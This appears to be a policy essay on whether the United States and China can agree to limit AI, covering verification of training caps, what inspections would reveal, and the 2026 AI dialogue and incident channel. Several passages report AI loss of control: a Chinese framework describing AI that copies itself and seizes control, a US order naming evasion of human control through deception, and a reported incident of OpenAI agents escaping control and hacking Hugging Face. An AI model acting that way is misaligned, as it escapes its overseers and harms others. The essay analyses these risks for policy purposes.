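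A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how shared danger could offset this. Suppose one state considers arming in secret. Let λ be the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone can react, T the state's expected net gain from trying, and S the amount that both states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. If discounting of the future is left out, monitoring deters the attempt when its chance τ of catching unfinished work satisfies

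τ ≥ (T/S − λ)/(1 − λ).

With λ at 0.1, T at 4 and S at 10, inspectors need a 33% chance of catching the work. If a runaway AI makes the race more dangerous, so that S rises to 20, they need only 11%. This assumes T stays the same, which is reasonable if a cheating state would face the runaway AI too. Fear therefore reduces the inspection an agreement needs, while hostility reduces the inspection a state can safely allow. An agreement is possible if states can safely allow at least as much inspection as it needs.

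Fear of misaligned AI may also make inspections more dangerous, an effect the model leaves out. A government that expects its rival's project to end in catastrophe has a reason to destroy the rival's data centres, and inspections could reveal where they are. The rival therefore has more reason to refuse inspectors, even though the same fear makes the government more willing to negotiate.

### How the superpowers made inspections safer

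The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is Coe and Vaynman's main example of how states can verify compliance without exposing other military secrets. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have free access to American factories either. In the second round, the Americans proposed continuous access to a single production plant. A sensor at the plant would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted missiles made there.

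The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about the risk, concluding that its generals objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet strength. The case shows that negotiators can reduce what an inspection reveals, and that governments may have exaggerated the danger. But Gorbachev was in power by then and relations were improving, so it does not show that clever design would have been enough for the hostile governments of 1983.

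Vaynman has since offered an explanation that depends less on friendship. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she argues in her book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Gorbachev's rise to power could fit her explanation as well as Rumer's. If she is right, a new leader in Washington or Beijing might make an AI agreement possible before relations improve.

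### What a rival could learn from each measure

Some AI measures reveal much less than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of doing safety research with a rival. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They assess four areas of research against these risks and judge the first two in the table easier to share than the others.

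| Area | Main worry | How partners could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | A partner hides a flaw that later lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and pay people who find flaws |
| Shared protocols, such as safety procedures | Governments bend the standards to favour their own companies | Write down what all sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems, or tampers with it | Share testing software rather than computing power |
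| Tests of what models can do | The tests teach a partner how to get more out of its own models | Avoid tests that involve national security |

This is encouraging for supporters of an agreement, because the tools for checking compliance are among the easiest things for rivals to develop together. But the table reflects expert judgement about risks, and the study doesn't assess the benefits, which are left to later work.

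An incident warning is the easiest measure to separate from military competition. The receiving government needs to know that a system has escaped, which computers it may have reached and how to block it, but not how the system works. Even so, the warning would reveal that the sender had built something able to escape, and perhaps which safeguards had failed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree beforehand on what counts as an AI incident and what information to pass to whom. Officials then wouldn't have to decide during an emergency how much to tell a rival.

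Two governments could also agree on how to test for dangerous abilities while keeping the results private. Sharing ordinary testing software reveals little, and Britain and Singapore have both published theirs. Methods for getting a model to do its best are more sensitive, because they can also increase its abilities. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A test for skill at designing pathogens also gives a malicious developer a score to aim for. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by agreeing on procedures and running the sensitive tests at home. But each would then know only that the other had promised to test, not what it had found or whether it had acted on the result.

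Safety research is harder to separate, because it can make the rival's AI better. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful. The leader therefore risks strengthening its rival by sharing such a method. Sharing research on detecting bad behaviour may be less risky than sharing research on producing good behaviour, because a detector does not itself make the system more capable.

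Scientists already share a good deal of this work. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, and it has stayed ahead since, through a trade war and a pandemic. However, most American papers in the field have no foreign authors, and academics can publish together without either government changing its plans. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on measuring nuclear tests. Relations had already thawed considerably by then, so the experiment is weaker evidence about hostile governments than it first appears.

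Washington and Beijing both want to keep model weights away from terrorists and criminals, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. But each government's spies would presumably like to steal the other's weights. If Washington helped Beijing secure its laboratories, it would shut out its own intelligence agencies, and a lagging state that relies partly on theft would lose even more by helping the leader. A state that describes its defences in detail also shows a thief where to look for gaps. Bucknall and colleagues propose common standards for security equipment and ways for a third party to confirm that a laboratory meets them without seeing the weights. Countries have long shared encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret.

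Caps on training are the hardest limits to separate from military power, because a cap that prevents a dangerous general model also prevents a militarily useful one. A state that is behind would also object to them, as it would to a freeze. Exceptions for harmless uses would preserve some civilian benefits, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would allow them for medicine and self-driving vehicles. But someone would then have to decide whether a large medical model was really medical, and a cap on all training was supposed to avoid that problem.

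### What the MIRI draft would reveal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes in detail how states might verify such a cap. The agreement it proposes would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which extra scrutiny begins under the South Korean and Chinese frameworks. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building.

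Most of the information that would expose a cheat would also be useful to an enemy.

| What a party would disclose | How it helps to catch cheating | What a hostile government could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Location, type and number of chips in every large cluster, updated at least every 90 days | Shows whether chips have gone missing | Choose targets for missiles or sabotage |
| Code and data for training runs above 10²² operations | Shows whether developers use only approved methods | Copy the methods or learn from the data |
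| Copies of models during and after monitored training | Lets experts test for dangerous abilities | Steal the model or study its weaknesses |
| Access to leading researchers for interviews | May uncover secret projects | Recruit or threaten them |

The draft includes some protection. Inspectors could not carry away data or storage devices, and staff would have only supervised access to training data. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. That is sensible, but those sites are also where a government would most likely hide a forbidden project. Coe and Vaynman defend a similar compromise in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which covered reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but left military bases mostly alone. Imperfect monitoring can be enough if cheating would take a long time, as it does with nuclear weapons, but cheating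 may take much less time with AI.

The MIRI draft sets up a technical body that would have to pass all the information it collects to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. This would make hostile governments uneasy because it would expose their secrets to each other, but MIRI expects both to insist on doing their own analysis. Coe and Vaynman suggest instead a neutral monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying, though they add that states may doubt its neutrality or fear that spies have infiltrated it.

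A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of every member of the governing council, initially the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft would also let parties use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against a state trying to build superintelligence. If Beijing refused an inspection, Washington might have to choose between leaving its suspicions unresolved and bombing a data centre whose location Beijing had disclosed. MIRI thinks the threat of such attacks would help make the agreement work, and it wants chips gathered in declared buildings partly because they would be easier to disable there.

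The superpowers gave each other this kind of information under the 1991 START I treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. But they did so as the Cold War was ending, and each had submarines that could retaliate even if the other used the coordinates to attack. A country that lost its main data centres would still have nuclear weapons, but it might not be able to restore its AI quickly.

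### Verification that reveals less

The best reply to these objections is that inspectors don't need to see most of what current methods would show them. To check a cap, they need to know roughly how much training a cluster is doing, but not what the model is for, whose data it uses or how its designers made it work. Engineers could try to build an equivalent of the 1987 missile sensor, which gave inspectors the answer to one question and no other information.

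The MIRI draft lists several methods that might do this. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, at least with the methods of 2025. Operators could therefore connect chips with slow cables, and inspectors could check the cables without reading the data they carried. Instruments outside the machines could measure heat, electricity use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Eventually the chips might report how they were used, or stop working unless someone could confirm that their use was permitted.

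Much of this does not yet exist in a form that rival states could rely on. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 it knew of no significant progress since. Fitting them to chips already in use might take another one or two years. Until then, the draft would require either people stationed permanently in data centres or the chips to be switched off. If chips could be disabled remotely, Chinese officials would want proof that Washington had no private way to turn theirs off, because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. Joint development in the open, which Bucknall and colleagues recommend, might provide that proof, but it would also require each side to share knowledge of its hardware.

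Even with perfect chip monitoring, states would still have to find secret clusters. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Small clusters matter more as training methods improve. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, but the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in eight months after one year of progress, and in less than a month after three. The draft would therefore also ban research on more efficient training. Chip sensors could not check that ban, which would require tracking researchers and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations.

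A cap on training would also do little about models that already exist. Armed forces could keep using them, so states would give up less by accepting the cap, but part of the danger would remain. MIRI considers it much harder to check what a finished model is doing than to check that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 it did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That judgement has quickly become dated, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor what models are working on, which would bring them much closer to commercial and military secrets than counting training operations would.

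Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification design matters only once both sides are open, at least in principle, to a deal. That is true of signing an agreement, but the less revealing verification tools would take years to build. If governments start work on them only when they are frightened enough to want a cap, they will have to rely at first on foreign inspectors in their data centres, the kind of verification that hostile states have found hardest to accept.

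## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and why

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They did not agree to any limits on AI, so they have not yet had to argue about inspectors in data centres. The talks still test premise 3, that both governments believe misaligned AI endangers its builder as much as the rival, because officials have had to name the dangers that worry them.

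### What each government has said about loss of control

Both governments have acknowledged the danger in writing. In November 2023 they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British summit on AI safety. It treats deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as separate sources of risk.

The two countries' policy documents also have a good deal in common. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. But concerns about reliability are usually about systems giving wrong answers rather than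 escaping their makers' control, so this overlap is only indirect evidence of shared concern about misalignment. The documents also can't show how much either president cares about what his officials have written.

In September 2024, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework that lists, among other risks, a future AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. The framework is guidance, not law, but few governments have described the fear of losing control of AI so plainly in an official document.

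Xi's own remarks are less specific. In Shenzhen he called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had made a similar appeal at the White House in September. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the appeal on 23 October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes him as also proposing that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

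"Human control" could mean a soldier who approves a strike, a company that can recall a faulty product, or a Communist Party that decides what chatbots may tell people. Summing up the September summit, Wang said the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That phrase suggests people with bad intentions more than a machine that nobody can stop. China is behind in AI and would benefit if fear of it slowed the Americans down, so its warnings may be sincere but are not strong evidence of what it would give up.

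American policy has changed more. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, and it listed the ability to evade human control through deception as one of the dangers of such models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for research into how to understand and control AI systems, but also for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that might set rules for them.

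Trump spoke about the danger repeatedly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and others had called for a slowdown. On 13 September he said that he worried about giving up America's edge over China and that winning would help to deal with the risks (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but did not say what kind. He also blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, 2026). A day later he said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong, smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

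These remarks combine two positions. One is that the worst predictions are false, which contradicts premise 3. The other is that the risks are real but staying ahead is the best protection against them. Aschenbrenner holds a version of the second, but he wants the leader to use part of its lead to proceed more cautiously, which Trump has shown little interest in doing.

On 9 November, within a week of midterm elections in which his party suffered losses, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's tone had softened. The change could reflect the election or new information about AI. At Shenzhen ten days later, Trump favoured "minimum guardrails" but said he would not allow strong regulation.

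The clearest American statement about loss of control came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC in September that he wanted the two countries to agree on what the main AI risks are, including runaway agents and non-state actors. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he also discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools. According to the newspaper, Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers, "not a group of agents", and said that laboratories could slow their research at any time.

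This is a sensible view of who should pay for the damage, but it makes loss of control sound like a problem of careless management. If American managers only need to be more careful, Washington can require that without a treaty with Beijing. An agreement is necessary only if careful managers might still lose control of their systems, or if Chinese managers might be less careful.

So premise 3 is at best partly true. Officials in both countries have called loss of control a danger, but neither president has said that his own country's most advanced AI project might destroy the country. The two governments also differ in how worried they appear, which matters because in the models of an AI race, one unworried government is enough to make both race.

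### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks followed a meeting in California in November 2023, where Biden and Xi tried to repair relations after the quarrels over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States. In Geneva, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, meaning above all the controls on chips, and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for making rules.

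The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. Six months later, Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Trump then returned to office, and in 2025 the two countries fought a trade war. They suspended it that autumn with a truce lasting until 10 November 2026.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The talks focused on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, the easiest subject for rivals to agree on. Bessent said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead in AI.

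Concerns other than misaligned AI brought the United States and China to talks in Geneva and Beijing. The Americans in Geneva were worried partly about China's use of AI, and the officials in Beijing were worried about criminals and terrorists.

### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an emergency line.

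The meeting was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry described it as the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry listed it after tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the truce. The trade talks were a convenient place to start because trade officials were already meeting regularly and were used to bargaining with each other. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could end too. The navies that ran the Incidents at Sea agreement were further removed from their governments' other disputes.

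Four days later, as Xi's state visit began, Trump appeared to rule out any agreement. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he wrote of super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, in a post quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China agreed, although Xi was calling for safeguards during the visit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials were discussing guardrails even as the president rejected them, which makes it hard to say what the American government believes about AI.

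The visit nevertheless ended on 25 September with an agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of it. The White House said the two countries had established a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". Both governments also announced a communication channel for incidents.

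Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an event had to be or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments sometimes keep such details secret, so the channel may be more developed than their public statements suggest. But a company that lost control of a system would have no public rule for deciding whether Beijing needed to be told.

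The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the channel might matter more in the long run than anything else the summit produced. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), the visit was "short on breakthroughs", and its other results included Chinese purchases of American coal, better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo. The two sides extended their truce by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) adds that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but, according to American officials, was falling behind on purchases of other farm goods and on deliveries of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need.

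The outcome was close to what Campbell (2026) had expected in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, just before the summit. He thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw room for narrower cooperation on its most dangerous risks.

### Did the November round take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance a dialogue meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

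The state-run China Daily replied with an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), which supported dialogue to prevent the abuse of AI. It also accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on chip exports.

It is unclear whether a separate round of the AI dialogue took place in November. Neither government appears to have announced one. Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November mentions AI safety but no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as set for that month. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or they may count the leaders' hour-long meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would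 advance the dialogue. Either way, the governments have published no shared testing methods, which were the most useful result Bessent had said he expected.

American officials made two claims about the leaders' meeting. Trump said he and Xi thought it would be good to have minimum guardrails for superintelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he admitted they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI.

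Xinhua's account includes neither claim. Its longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), reports that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation, and that Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control. Chinese summaries of summits often leave things out, so Xi may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported. But Bessent may also have described Xi's usual phrase about human control as a promise about military AI. Until Beijing confirms the promise, it is risky to treat the Shenzhen understanding as a Chinese commitment.

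### Three explanations

The United States and China held no talks on AI in 2025, but within a year they had a dialogue and an agreed channel. Fear of AI is one possible reason. Another is that the trade truce and the run of summits had already eased relations. A third is that the United States believed it was far enough ahead to make small offers without threatening its lead.

| Explanation | Timing | Content | Chip controls |
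|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Soon after alarming models or incidents, whatever the state of trade talks | The feared danger, with duties that cost something | Uncertain: Washington might trade them for Chinese restraint or tighten them out of alarm |
| Easier relations | At summits, alongside trade deals | Whatever is easy to announce | Unchanged or looser, to avoid spoiling the mood |
| A confident leader | When Washington feels well ahead | Steps that cost the leader nothing | Outside the talks, and perhaps tighter |

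The timing suggests that easier relations helped bring about these agreements. The Geneva talks followed one leaders' meeting, and the Lima statement came out of another. In 2026 the two governments discussed AI at a summit in May, agreed on the channel at a summit in September and returned to the subject at a summit in November. They held no official AI dialogue during the trade war of 2025, although the United States was already ahead in AI and scientists were already warning about loss of control. However, an administration much less interested in AI safety also took office that year, so the trade war may not fully explain the lack of dialogue.

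Governments save announcements for summits, so this pattern would also tend to appear even if fear were the real cause. The better evidence is that Bessent and He negotiated the channel inside the trade talks. Bessent said in September that relations had regained much of their stability since the previous autumn. He and Bessent had spent a year settling disputes over tariffs and soybeans, so they could add an AI hotline fairly easily. It is hard to imagine them doing so in the spring of 2025.

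The timing is weaker evidence that fear led to the agreement. The Hugging Face incident and the calls for a slowdown came before the September agreement, and the proposed alert system looks like a natural response to them. But AI was already on the agenda in Beijing in May, so these late-summer events probably did not start the process. The main fear in May was misuse by non-state actors, and the argument from shared danger is not needed to explain cooperation on that, since rivals have often cooperated against terrorists and pirates.

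Fear of misalignment shows most clearly in the content of the talks. A government that expected no accidents would have little reason to want a line for reporting them. In May officials talked mainly about non-state actors, and by September Bessent was also listing runaway agents. This change is small, and the evidence for it is largely one official's remarks to a television channel, but it is what supporters of the argument would predict.

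The governments' promises fit the other two explanations at least as well. Neither government has promised to hold back a model, open a laboratory to the other or run a particular test. We might expect a frightened government to ask for more than a telephone line. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thought the two leaders would want something relatively easy to show results and build trust. He was talking about farm trade, which he considered more straightforward than AI, but an incident channel without agreed rules is also easy to announce.

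The United States discussed AI safety without offering concessions on chip controls, which is the best evidence that it acted as a confident leader. Bessent kept the controls out of the September proposal, and the US government tightened them three days before Trump met Xi. AsiaOne reports that after the summit Bessent called Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, the most advanced that China could buy with a licence, and judged China's own chipmakers to be "probably many years behind". He also insisted that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

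The November restrictions may instead owe more to disagreement in Washington than to any plan for negotiating with China. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had disagreed in public about chip policy.

The administration also does not always sound confident. Trump keeps warning that America could lose its edge, and Bessent wants American labs to stay ahead partly because he considers Chinese models dangerous. A government sure of its country's lead would have less reason to worry about either. American confidence also cannot explain why China agreed, since Beijing got no relief from the chip controls in return.

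In August 2022 China cancelled military and climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But three days after the new chip restrictions of 16 November 2026, it received Trump with unusual warmth. Ng reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Two possible reasons have little to do with misaligned AI. China may care less about American chips than it used to, as it has ordered few H200s while building up its own industry. It may also have thought that a good relationship with Trump was worth more than a protest.

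Easier relations seem to be the best explanation for why the two governments agreed in 2026, and America's wish to protect its lead for why they agreed on so little. Fear of misalignment probably helped put runaway agents on the list and may have made the alert system seem more urgent, but there is little evidence that it would have been enough to produce an agreement by itself. This ranking could easily be wrong, because the three causes operated in the same few months and most of what officials said to each other is private.

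Events in the coming months may make it clearer which explanation is right. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but according to AsiaOne's account, which comes from Reuters, whether it continues depends on a fourth summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapsed and the AI dialogue went on, fear would look more important than it does now. If China suspended the dialogue along with the trade talks, that would favour the view that political relations come first. If Washington began offering China chips in exchange for safety commitments, that would suggest it was willing to give up some of its lead to reduce the danger.

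### Which grade of agreement this is

The United States and China have agreed, at least in principle, to warn and communicate with each other, which is the lightest grade of agreement. They have announced a channel and a dialogue, and officials have met at least once. There is no public record of either side using the channel, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether it works.

The United States and China have not reached the middle grade of agreement, which covers shared safety tests and standards. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a step towards it, but neither government has promised to use the methods exchanged. Wang Yi's call for common rules and Trump's minimum guardrails are compatible with either such an agreement or years of inaction.

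The United States and China are not close to agreeing on a limit to AI development. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Xi has not asked for one in his published remarks. Bessent said that laboratories can slow down whenever they like, which leaves the decision with the companies. The promise on military decisions, if China made it, would not limit development.

Sceptics have good reason to be unimpressed. Rumer would recognise the pattern of a modest agreement that follows better relations and may not outlast them. Trachtenberg already accepts open communication between adversaries, so a hotline does not refute him. A sceptic could add that the United States conceded nothing and kept restricting chips, as one would expect from a rival that regards AI mainly as a source of power.

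Supporters can fairly reply that relations have not improved as much as this suggests. The truce was renewed for two months, the dispute over Taiwan is unresolved, and there are new export controls. The two governments therefore agreed on something about AI without a rapprochement. They also did so under an American president who dismisses the worst fears about the technology, which suggests that the lightest grade of agreement can succeed even when premise 3 is barely true. The hotline of 1963 was similarly modest, and the superpowers were glad to have it four years later.

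But this defence supports only the weaker version of the argument. If a warning channel can work without both governments believing in the danger, its existence is weak evidence that they do. Common tests would be stronger evidence, because each side would have to give up some secrecy and some freedom to release models when it liked.

Abiri proposes in Caixin that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. This is a good subject because both countries already have the beginnings of such rules. But the American scheme for showing new models to the government early is voluntary, and Trump would have to promise China that he would impose the kind of duty on American companies that he has so far been reluctant to impose. Xi would also face an awkward choice, because Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, and once a model's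 weights are public, nobody can recall it if a test missed something.
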